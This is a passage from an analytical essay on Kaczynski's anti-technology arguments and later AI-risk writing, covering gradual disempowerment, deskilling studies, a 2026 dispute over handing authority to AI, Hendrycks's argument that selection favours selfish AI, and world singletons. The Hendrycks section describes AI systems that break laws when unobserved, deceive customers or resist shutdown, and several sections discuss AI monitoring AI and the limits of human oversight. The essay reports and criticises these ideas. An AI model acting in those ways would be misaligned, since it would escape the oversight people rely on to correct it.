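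In the second case, only a few people keep control. An average man might still control his own car or computer, while a tiny elite controls the large systems. Kaczynski says this is already so, but he expects better techniques to give the elite more power over the masses, whose work will no longer be needed. A ruthless elite might exterminate them, and a more humane one might reduce the birth rate until they died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would look after everyone's physical needs, supply wholesome hobbies and treat anyone who became dissatisfied. People might be happy under such care, perhaps after engineers had removed their need for the power process, but Kaczynski thinks they would have the status of domestic animals. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that Elon Musk similarly thinks superintelligence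 will make people "like pet Labradors".

Kurzweil reprinted the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), where it reached readers who might never have opened the manifesto. He put it under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge" and named its author only on the next page. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, recalls in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that Kurzweil gave him a partial preprint in a hotel bar during a conference in the autumn of 1998. The passage troubled Joy more than anything else in the preprint. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, yet Joy admitted that he "saw some merit in the reasoning".

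Joy took his worries to his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer. Hillis told him that Kurzweil's merger of people and robots would come gradually and that people would get used to it. That would not be reassuring as an answer to Kaczynski, because in Kaczynski's account people lose control by getting used to each change. Joy concluded that researchers should give up some lines of work.

### Gradual disempowerment

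Thirty years after the manifesto, AI researchers Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion through a different argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these institutions cannot function without human work and thought. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century. Firms have to please consumers, most of whom have money to spend because firms need their work.

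If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that need disappears. As wages shrink, consumers lose influence. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to give its citizens a say. People might use politics to protect their economic position, but the companies that gain from replacing them can spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion. Individuals and firms also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes the replacement more likely.

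Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich, perhaps through a basic income, but lose their influence over what the economy produces. The loss is easy to miss because growth looks excellent. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy. The researchers write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

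*Gradual Disempowerment* is closest to Kaczynski's second case, in which the masses lose their importance along with their work, but Kulveit and colleagues extend the loss to everyone. Even an elite may lose control, because owners who insist on close human oversight may lose out to owners who don't. In Kaczynski's first case, people lose control because they no longer understand the decisions, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* they could understand every decision and still be unable to change it, because no institution would need their cooperation.

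Kulveit and colleagues also disagree with Kaczynski about the present. They think today's institutions satisfy human preferences fairly well, and they look for ways to preserve human influence. Kaczynski thinks the technological system has already deprived people of autonomy, and he wants to destroy that system. Someone can therefore accept the newer argument without accepting his politics.

Many governments that live on oil revenue give their citizens little say, as the argument predicts, but Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can outlast a government's financial need for its people. Norway is only a partial test, though, because its firms and ministries still need Norwegian workers.

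*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is doubtful, because if AI destroyed wages faster than anything replaced them, firms would lose their customers, and the slump could cut off the money that pays for AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to account for a growing share of economic activity, but machines would have to do so before firms ran out of customers.

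### Evidence of lost skills

If Kaczynski is right, people who rely on machines should become worse at doing without them. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps in late 2021. The clinics used the tool only on some days, so the researchers could compare unassisted colonoscopies from before and after it was introduced.

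Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged over 27 years of experience.

The study was observational, however. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients differed between the two periods and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which can affect how much they find. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had lost skill. But the average did fall from 0.54 to 0.43, which weakens the objection. That drop of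 about a fifth matches the fall in the main measure and only narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, which matter more, did not change.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used an AI tool, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

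| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. The experienced doctors' results are precise enough that a lasting loss as large as the one among the Polish doctors is unlikely, although the two studies counted different things. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days. If so, they had got used to waiting for a prompt, a habit that may fade once the prompts stop.

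Randomised experiments with chatbots give firmer evidence of cause, but they measure effects only over minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. These participants solved 57% of the last three problems, against 74% for people who had worked alone, and skipped almost twice as many. The experiment had probably kept more of the weaker participants in the AI group than in the other group. A second experiment, with 585 people, corrected this. The gap narrowed to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

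In the second experiment, the 61% of AI users who mainly asked for answers solved only 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison does not prove that asking for answers caused the lower scores, but two other experiments support that explanation. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who requested help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was gone, especially if they had done less of their own thinking. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) likewise concludes that the effect depends on how people use AI, and that using it less is not enough by itself to improve their unaided work.

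These studies show that some kinds of AI use can weaken unaided performance, at least for a while, but not that anyone lost control of a machine. The Polish clinics switched their AI off on set days, and the Norwegian researchers removed theirs. Participants had either already learned the skill or practised it for a quarter of an hour. Kaczynski's third step would be more likely to happen over a generation, if young doctors and engineers never learned to work without AI because nobody saw a reason to teach them.

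This may show up in programming sooner than in medicine. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026 and is speeding up the development of the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Engineers who no longer write the code have to review it. If Claude produces it faster than they can read it carefully, they must rely on tests, spot checks and other AI systems.

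Reviewing code also takes skills that people may not acquire if they rely heavily on AI. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study in which people with access to AI were worse at reading and debugging code, particularly when they used the AI passively. But the 90% figure measures only who writes the code. A company is still in control if its staff decide what to build, test the result and can reject it, even if they write none of the code. The figure would be evidence for Kaczynski if Anthropic could no longer judge Claude's code or manage without it, but the figure doesn't show whether either is true.

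### Whether people can take decisions back

People often take back tasks they have delegated to machines. At Zhou's hospital unit, doctors tried an AI tool for three months, found no significant improvement in adenoma detection, and stopped using it. That was easy because the tool had not helped and the unit had changed little to use it. Kaczynski is concerned with machines that do help, in a society that has reorganised itself around them. The right to switch them off is then much less useful, unless people also keep the staff, training and equipment they would need to manage without them. Airlines and hospitals pay for such back-up systems, but a firm that does so has higher costs than one that does not.

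Human supervision can also worsen results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, barely above the 74% of those without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial was small and didn't involve real patients, but a hospital that looked only at those scores would be tempted to remove the physician, as Kaczynski's second step predicts.

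A supervisor may also fail to notice mistakes. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, a much higher error rate than a system in clinical use would have, so the experiment provides little information about how often this happens in hospitals. But it does show that a person's approval of an AI's output is weak evidence that the person checked it.

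Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could supervise AI labour at all, because there would be too much of it and it would move too fast. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using AI to monitor other AI systems and to keep trustworthy systems ahead of untrustworthy ones. Barak does not think the world is on course to succeed. His approach would require a limit on the speed of progress, and he does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

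Supervision by AI makes people depend on the supervising AI, but it can still be an improvement because checking work is sometimes much easier than doing it. For example, mathematicians can trust a long AI-written proof without following every line if it has been confirmed by a proof checker, a far simpler program that they understand. Nobody has a similar program for checking whether a budget is fair or a war is necessary. For such decisions, people would have to trust the supervising AI's judgement as well as its calculations.

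### The dispute of November 2026

Kaczynski took it for granted that nobody would propose handing power to machines, but by 2026 some people in the AI industry were discussing it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, spoke at Harvard in October of a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says insiders agree on this because they think it inevitable, whether or not they think it good. Ball urged his audience to reject the idea, and published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). In *Handing over humanity*, an employee of a large AI company was similarly resigned, telling Teslo (2026) that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome" but that he could see no other option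 once superintelligence arrived.

On 25 November Mills reported in Axios that some employees of Anthropic believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that people should drive less once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers, and that refusing to give AI control likewise becomes irrational or even unethical once it is clearly better at preventing disasters. Mills also cited a February interview in which Dario Amodei favoured letting AI make decisions when lives or safety are at stake. She added that he had spoken of many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

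Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wants AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question with old arguments about autocracy, saying that people should not give up governing themselves even if a dictator decided faster. He distinguished giving up self-government from letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish, which he thinks is desirable in many cases. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its story.

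Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found the reply consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) says it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

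Amodei's comparison with autocracy is a good answer to the argument from self-driving cars. He rejects the assumption that better results are always reason enough to delegate, and Kaczynski's second step depends on that assumption. Amodei is also more specific than Sam Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang, who have called for "human control." Humans are in control in Kaczynski's second case too, but they are a tiny elite. Amodei at least says which people should be in charge, because he insists on democratic processes.

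His distinction between tasks and government is harder to maintain. Voters already delegate a great deal without giving up power. Few members of a parliament could set interest rates competently, but parliament can change the central bank's mandate or its governor, and it can hire other economists to assess the bank's performance. Societies could treat AI the same way as long as people keep enough independent expertise to oversee it. But much of governing consists of tasks such as forecasting, drafting laws and deciding who qualifies for a benefit. An AI could take over each of these for good reasons, without anyone voting to let it govern. If people later voted to replace the AI, but the new officials had to rely on it to tell them what had gone wrong, the vote would change very little.

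Amodei accepts that people may need to slow or stop using AI to develop more powerful AI if they cannot supervise it adequately. Anthropic would then have to recognise when its own staff could no longer do so, and competition from rivals gives it a reason to delay.

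## The argument that competition will eliminate humans

In his manifesto, Kaczynski described people losing control by relying on machines that served them well. He later made the harsher argument that competition between organisations would destroy humanity, even if nobody ever handed a decision to a machine. *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* (Kaczynski, 2011) set out the theory behind this argument, and he then expanded it into a chapter of *Anti-Tech Revolution*.

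### Self-propagating systems

Kaczynski defines a self-propagating system as one that tends to promote its own survival and spread, by growing or by producing new systems that resemble it. Organisms are the obvious example, but he also includes beehives, nations, corporations, political parties and schools of thought. Such systems don't need to intend the result, since bees propagate the hive and plants compete without meaning to.

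He begins with natural selection, the principle that the systems best suited to survive and spread tend to do so better than the rest, and then adds seven propositions.

1. In any rich enough environment, self-propagating systems arise, and selection gives them increasingly complex and subtle ways of surviving and spreading.
2. In the short term, selection favours systems that pursue immediate advantage with little or no regard for the long term.
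3. Systems that are parts of a larger system come to depend on it and on the particular conditions inside it.
4. Transport and communication limit the area over which a system can operate.
5. For human groups this is the only consistent limit on area, and selection produces some groups that come close to it.
6. Now that transport is fast and communication almost instant, selection produces some groups that span the globe, and would still do so if machines replaced people.
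7. Power therefore tends to collect in a fairly small number of global systems.

The third proposition follows from the second. A company that spends money preparing for economic collapse loses business to one that does not, so the surviving companies are unprepared. Likewise, the global competitors all depend on a climate, an atmosphere and an economy that stay within certain limits, but none can hold back to protect those limits without falling behind. Kaczynski concludes that they will push conditions so far outside the limits that perhaps only bacteria, algae and other simple organisms will survive.

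He also draws on the finding, from research into industrial accidents, that breakdowns are most likely in complex, tightly linked systems, where a failure in one part spreads quickly to the others. When an ancient kingdom collapsed, its neighbours could carry on, but he thinks fast transport and communication have removed this protection.

Kaczynski offers the theory as a solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers have found no signals from other civilisations when so many planets seem suitable for life. Kurzweil had objected that a large number of civilisations would not all happen to destroy themselves. Kaczynski replies that they would if the same process operated in each. The paradox gives the theory little support, because Kaczynski also calls the usual estimate of the number of civilisations wildly overoptimistic. If there are very few, the lack of signals needs no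 special explanation.

### The forest kingdoms

Kaczynski illustrates the second proposition by imagining several small rival kingdoms in a forest. A kingdom that clears more land can feed more people and raise a larger army. Kingdoms that clear their trees conquer any that spare them, until reckless kingdoms rule the whole region and the loss of the forest ruins them all.

Some invented numbers show what the story depends on. Suppose each kingdom starts with 20 units of cleared land and 80 of forest. The reckless kingdom clears 8 units a year, and a restrained kingdom clears 2. A kingdom can conquer a rival once it has 1.5 times as much cleared land.

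| Year | Reckless kingdom | One restrained kingdom | Ratio | Two restrained allies | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 40 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 28 | 22 | 1.27 | 44 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 36 | 24 | 1.50 | 48 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 60 | conquered | | 60 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 100 | conquered | | 80 | 1.25 |

The reckless kingdom conquers a single restrained kingdom in year 2, eight years before its own forest runs out, so the restrained kingdom falls before it can benefit from being right about the long term. If two restrained kingdoms defend each other, however, the reckless kingdom never reaches the ratio it needs to conquer them. By year 10 it has no forest left to clear, while the allies still have 120 units between them. The allies could even have conquered it in year 1, when they had 44 units to its 28.

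A restrained kingdom can also survive alone if it is slightly less restrained. At 5 units a year, it has 70 units in year 10, so the ratio is only 1.43, and it still has 30 units of forest. But if a 10% lead were enough for conquest, the kingdom would fall in the first year. Restraint is therefore a severe disadvantage in competition only when a small lead is decisive and restrained competitors cannot join forces.

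The second edition of *Anti-Tech Revolution* (Kaczynski, 2020) cites the archaeologist Steven LeBlanc, who argues that a group that outgrows its resources can often seize the territory of a more careful neighbour because it has more warriors. LeBlanc admits that this is oversimplified. Kaczynski suggests that something similar contributed to the collapse of the ancient Maya, but concedes that historians dispute the causes.

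His most recent example is the American market in subprime mortgages, loans to people who might never be able to repay. Lenders who stayed out risked losing business to those who joined, and many who joined went bankrupt after 2007. Yet JPMorgan Chase, which had held back from the riskiest mortgage securities, survived and took over two failing rivals in 2008. The crash came before competition had eliminated the cautious firms, which can happen wherever reckless ones fail quickly enough.

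### Hybrids and uploaded minds

Some proponents of the singularity, including Kurzweil, expect people to survive this competition by merging with machines. Kaczynski considers three ways people might live indefinitely: by preserving their present bodies, by becoming part machine, or by "uploading" their minds into computers. He seriously doubts that anyone could copy a brain accurately enough, but for the sake of argument he grants that all three will become feasible and that the technological system will not collapse. He then asks why any organisation would continue to maintain people in any of these forms.

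Kaczynski argues that organisations under competitive pressure will keep unaltered people only while they give better value than any substitute. People are expensive because they need food, housing, schooling and medical care, and they spend much of their time asleep. A substitute only has to be better at the technical decisions that help an organisation survive in the short term, so it does not need general intelligence. It would not have to understand music or make conversation, since those skills are useless to an organisation that has no people to deal with.

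Governments already look after many people who are of no use to them, such as prisoners serving life sentences. Kaczynski answers that they do so because they still need everyone else, and most people feel compassion for the helpless and would resent a system that threatened to discard them in old age. Once nobody is useful, he thinks, governments will no longer have this reason to look after people. He cites cuts in pensions and benefits in the United States and Europe as an early sign. That evidence is weak. Public spending on pensions has grown as a share of the economy in most rich countries since 2000, mainly because their populations have aged.

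Kaczynski expects artificial parts to replace the biological parts of a human-machine hybrid as soon as they are better value, just as he expects machines to replace whole people. Even if some living tissue remained, he thinks competition would eliminate love, compassion, the sense of beauty and the desire for freedom wherever they were a disadvantage. He thinks uploaded minds would either go through the same changes or be replaced by software with no human origin.

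Kurzweil believes that a person could survive having their brain replaced bit by bit. He may be right, since people change a great deal between childhood and old age without dying. But people usually hope to become wiser or kinder, whereas in Kaczynski's account competition decides which changes last. Someone who survived a thousand years of this competition might have kept nothing that Kurzweil wanted to preserve.

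Kaczynski also uses Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns against him. Nearly all the species that have ever lived have died out leaving no descendants, and extinctions become more frequent when the environment changes quickly. If technological change is about to become explosive, human-machine hybrids and uploaded minds should expect short lives. The comparison is loose, because a species cannot redesign itself and an uploaded mind perhaps could. Still, it shows that Kurzweil cannot assume faster progress means longer life.

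The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar forecast without Kaczynski's hostility to technology. In *Robot* (1999), he compared people with the marsupials of South America, many of which died out after competitors arrived from the north. In a completely free market, he wrote, robot companies would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He thought governments could delay this for a long time by taxing the robots' output to support people. Moravec regarded intelligent machines as humanity's children and was content for them to inherit the world.

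Economists can object that people could find work without being better than machines at anything. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at every task, because each can specialise in the tasks for which it gives up the least other output. But the work left for people might not pay enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after tractors and lorries arrived, yet the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960.

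Unlike horses, people own property and can vote. Someone who owns machines, or whose government taxes machines, can live well without being useful to anybody. Kaczynski must therefore also assume that people who are no longer needed will lose their property and votes. The argument about gradual disempowerment gives reasons to fear this. If people keep them, their survival won't depend on how their value compares with a machine's.

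### Selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes a more careful argument of the same kind, but applies it to the AI systems themselves. He uses three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. He argues that AI systems meet all three because companies build many different ones, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

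Hendrycks expects the most successful AI systems to be selfish, meaning they spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. He compares a company that orders its AI never to break the law with a competitor that orders its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable. If the competitor earns more, other companies will imitate it.

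Biologists have explained how kindness can evolve, and Hendrycks goes through their explanations to see whether any would protect people. Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person would have the equivalent of 11 days to think during each second of a conversation, and might gain little from the exchange. Kin selection depends on relatedness. Help for a relative tends to spread when

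r × b > c

where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is the cost to the helper. Between a person and an AI *r* is close to zero, so the benefit would have to be enormous. (Hendrycks states this condition the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) He adds that AI systems may be closely related to one another, in which case kin selection would lead them to favour their own kind.

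He is no more confident that intelligent machines would reason their way to kindness. That would require moral truths that reason can discover and that are good for people, and machines that act on them. A machine that concluded it should maximise pleasure might decide that digital minds use space and energy more efficiently than people do.

The argument's weak point is its broad use of the word "selfish". Hendrycks says that an AI which takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, applies the word to an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems if those systems are harder to interpret. By this definition, selection will certainly favour some selfish systems, but many of them could be honest and obedient. Hendrycks needs the stronger claim that selection favours systems that deceive people or resist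 being switched off.

People do much of the selecting, which counts against that claim. Breeders chose dogs for traits they wanted, and most dogs are friendlier to people than wolves are. But breeders also selected for appearance, which produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe. Hendrycks similarly argues that an AI system can spread by seeming useful as well as by being useful, and that customers cannot always tell the difference. The danger of selection therefore depends on how well people can test what they are choosing.

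Hendrycks differs most from Kaczynski over what can be done. He thinks selection among AI systems is certain but can vary in strength, and he wants companies and governments to weaken it by cooperating. In his example of an arms race, a government is sure it will lose a war unless it gives its weapons more autonomy, which carries a 10% chance of losing control of them. Suppose autonomy would prevent defeat if the government kept control. Taking the risk then has the lower expected harm if losing control is less than ten times as bad as losing the war. Governments might want to cooperate because neither side would have a reason to take this risk if each could be sure that the other wouldn't.

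### Whether one world authority would end the competition

A more drastic remedy is to remove the competition between powers. *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its territory. Such an order could be good, bad or neutral, but Bostrom suggests that a good one might solve coordination problems that many independent powers cannot. He has also proposed that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. According to the discussion site LessWrong, he bases this on a long historical trend towards higher levels of organisation.

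Kaczynski accepts that one system might defeat all the others, or that several might agree to stop fighting, but he gives three reasons why the peace would not last.

The world would still be complex and tightly linked, so a local failure could spread everywhere. Engineers put barriers between the parts of a chemical plant to stop failures from spreading. Doing the same for the whole world would take a detailed plan for its economic and political development, and Kaczynski thinks no such plan could succeed.

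Victory would also remove the outside threat that had held the winners together. Kaczynski quotes Benjamin Franklin's remark that once a party has gained its general point, "each member becomes intent upon his particular interest". His historical examples include the quarrels between the American states after they won independence from Britain. That example also counts against him, because the states responded by adopting a constitution that gave them a common government and ended the tariffs between them. Their union broke apart in 1861, but they had shown that rivals can strengthen their institutions after a common enemy has gone.

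Finally, new competitors would keep appearing inside the peaceful world, and selection would make them better at avoiding detection or suppression. Kaczynski mentions drug cartels and hackers, but thinks legal organisations such as new corporations and political movements matter more. Bureaucracies and armies can also start serving themselves instead of the governments that created them.

Bostrom's definition cannot settle this dispute, because it assumes that a singleton can prevent such threats, and Kaczynski denies that anything could. But Kaczynski's evidence comes from human groups, whose members always have interests of their own. A singleton run by exact copies of one AI might have no factions, and selection requires variation. Hendrycks's point that varied groups cope better with a changing world is a reason to doubt that the copies would stay identical. Letting them learn and specialise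 would make the singleton more capable, but it would also make the copies differ from one another.

Kaczynski considers a similar objection based on the body of a mammal, in which millions of cells cooperate without any outside threat. He replies that evolution needed millions of generations, each usually with millions of individuals, to produce the mechanisms that keep cells cooperating, whereas there are only dozens or perhaps hundreds of contenders for world power, and a single serious failure could rule out further attempts. This is his best argument against trusting world peace to emerge by itself, but it is weaker against people who design institutions deliberately, as the American states did.

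Few of the singularity's opponents would welcome a singleton, even if it worked. Anarchists could hardly accept an authority that nobody can overthrow, and a bad singleton might last as long as a good one.

### Whether restraint can survive

In a review of *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Jacobi, a former political associate of Kaczynski's, wrote that few if any of the theory's propositions were even open to dispute, although he thought the book's plan for a revolution contradicted its first chapter. Kaczynski claimed less for the theory, calling the principle of selection "an obvious tautology" that "tells us nothing new" and saying that he could not prove the propositions. In the book, he wrote that he was going "out on a limb" and that people could rationally disagree.

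Kaczynski does not always keep to this. When he attacks the hope of immortality, he says that natural selection "guarantees" that organisations will act mainly for their own survival and spread. The tautology that whatever survives best survives best cannot guarantee that, because the best survivor might be a careful kingdom with a reliable ally.

His reply about the mammal raises another problem. Selection acts on many competitors over many generations, but there is only one world-system and a few dozen global powers. If selection among them is too weak to make them cooperate, it may also be too weak to make them all reckless. Kaczynski himself argues that governments remain inefficient because there are only about two hundred countries and they seldom disappear. A government that can survive decades of inefficiency can presumably survive some restraint as well. He could answer that eliminating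 a habit that weakens a country takes far less selection than building a complex mechanism, and that one conquest may be enough. That is true when the habit makes the country lose its independence, but most environmental laws weaken a country far less.

Kaczynski discusses one possible counterexample, the Pacific island of Tikopia, which covers less than two square miles and had about 1,300 inhabitants. Its settlers badly damaged the island in their first 800 years, then changed how they produced food and avoided economic collapse for some 2,000 more. He notes that they exterminated whole clans in at least two wars, and argues that the theory does not apply to them because their society was simple and had no advanced technology. That limit is reasonable, but it means that only the modern world, whose outcome is still unknown, can fully test his prediction.

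Better evidence exists for judging the narrower claim that competition drives out restraint. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for centuries without ruining them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Successful communities kept outsiders out, watched one another, and punished offenders lightly at first and more heavily if they persisted. Ostrom also described communities that failed. Her successful cases show that rivals can restrain themselves under common rules. But the villagers were not trying to conquer one another, so the cases do not show how armed rivals would agree on such rules.

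The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is closer to Kaczynski's case, because it bound competing countries and companies. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, including the CFCs used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. The treaty restricts trade in these chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out lost markets instead of gaining an advantage. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell, and the ozone layer is recovering.

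Kaczynski would point to carbon dioxide emissions and nuclear weapons, which governments have not eliminated. He also argues that the organisations best at blunting public opposition gain the most power. The companies that made CFCs did resist regulation at first, but they had substitutes to sell and lost little by switching. Fossil fuels are much harder to replace, and a government that gave up its most capable AI might fear losing a war. These cases suggest that agreements last when restraint requires little sacrifice, others can detect cheating, and those who stay out are worse off for it.

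Kaczynski's second proposition therefore holds for rivals who can quickly gain a decisive lead and cannot hold one another to agreements. He has not shown that these conditions must always hold, so he cannot call global disaster "a near certainty". His point about upkeep is harder to rebut, because it requires neither a collapse nor especially fierce competition. If people stop being useful and lose their power over the organisations that support them, they will live only as long as whoever holds that power wants them to. Merging with machines would not protect them, since whoever holds the power could still decide which parts of them to keep.

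## Whether technology takes away freedom and purpose

Many critics would object even if machines kept everyone alive and comfortable. Early in his manifesto, reprinted in *The Road to Revolution*, Kaczynski (2008) concedes that the technological system may one day achieve a low level of suffering. He thought this would follow a long and painful adjustment and would permanently reduce people to "engineered products and mere cogs in the social machine".

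Zerzan thinks that even in a comfortable future people would lack direct experience, and Kaczynski thinks they would lack goals that take real effort. The Austrian-born social critic Ivan Illich worried that people lose the ability to manage without machines. Zerzan and Kaczynski also believe that foragers had what modern people are missing, and anthropologists have collected enough evidence to test that claim.

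### Zerzan on direct experience

Zerzan dates the loss earlier than almost any other critic. In *Future Primitive*, he argues that for about two million years people lived with little division of labour, plenty of leisure and equality between the sexes. The archaeologist Thomas Wynn had concluded that making a stone handaxe took the intelligence of a modern adult, yet tools hardly changed for more than a million years. Zerzan infers that early people could have developed art and farming but refused because they were satisfied with their lives.

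In his account, specialisation then developed so slowly that nobody noticed. It caused small divisions in the community, which people tried to repair with ritual, art and probably language. People learned from these practices to order and control the world, and went on to domesticate plants and animals. Farming in turn supported priests, kings, drudgery and war.

In *Running on Emptiness*, Zerzan counts language and number among the losses. He argues that a symbol stands in for a thing and leaves out most of what the senses would take in, so people who live through symbols are further from the world and from one another. He writes that symbols "at first mediated reality and then replaced it".

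In a newspaper column about chatbots, Zerzan and Artxmis (2023) complain that people are now outsourcing thinking, although they deny that the machines think. They also ask whether symbolic culture is worth so much if a machine can copy it so easily. That question is awkward for Zerzan because, if essays and paintings were always a poor substitute for direct experience, people lose little when machines take them over. His theory better supports the complaint that people will also turn to machines for company and advice. If machines did everything better, nobody would need to deal directly with another person or with the natural world.

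Later evidence has weakened Zerzan's account of prehistory. Archaeologists have since dated engraved ochre from Blombos Cave in South Africa to about 75,000 years ago, and shell beads from Morocco to about 140,000. People therefore used symbols for more than 100,000 years before anyone farmed, so it is hard to believe that symbols soon led to farming. The foragers Zerzan admires also have languages, stories and rituals, so if they are as free as he thinks, symbols did not prevent their freedom. He admitted to Gizmodo that his critique of language is his most speculative. His claim about specialisation is more plausible, because people who depend on experts do lose some control over their lives, regardless of what happened in prehistory.

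### The power process

In the manifesto, Kaczynski first argues that people have a need, probably biological, for what he calls the power process, which means setting a goal, working for it, and reaching it often enough to avoid despair. He says most people also need autonomy, which means working on their own initiative and under their own direction. Half a dozen people who plan something together can satisfy this need, but an employee who follows strict orders can't, nor can a member of a group so large that one voice makes no difference.

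Kaczynski sorts human drives into those people can satisfy with minimal effort, those that take serious effort, and those they cannot satisfy however hard they try. Only the second kind exercises the power process. Hunger was a drive of this kind for a hunter. In an industrial society, Kaczynski says, most people get food mainly by being obedient, after a little training. He also says they can no longer make themselves secure, because their security depends on strangers who run nuclear plants or manage the economy.

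People fill the gap with "surrogate activities", goals they adopt mainly to have something to work towards. Kaczynski counts an activity as a surrogate if a person would not seriously miss it when he had to spend most of his time meeting his physical needs in a varied and interesting way. He thinks the Japanese emperor Hirohito, a distinguished marine biologist, would not have missed marine biology. He puts most science, sport, art and money-making in the same category, but considers love a real goal.

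If machines did everything better, food and shelter would take no effort, and everyone's security would depend on decisions they could not influence. Many surrogate activities would suffer too. A runner can enjoy a race although cars are faster, but a medical researcher who wants to cure a disease would only delay the cure by doing the work herself. People would be left with hobbies and with goals that involve other people, such as love and status.

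Kaczynski's test doesn't separate modern life from foraging as neatly as he wants. The Hadza of Tanzania meet their needs through varied and interesting work, but the anthropologist James Woodburn, who lived with them around 1960, found that the men spent a lot of time gambling for arrows. Kaczynski also sees it as a bad sign that a scientist who solves one problem immediately moves on to the next, but a hunter who kills an antelope also has to go out again.

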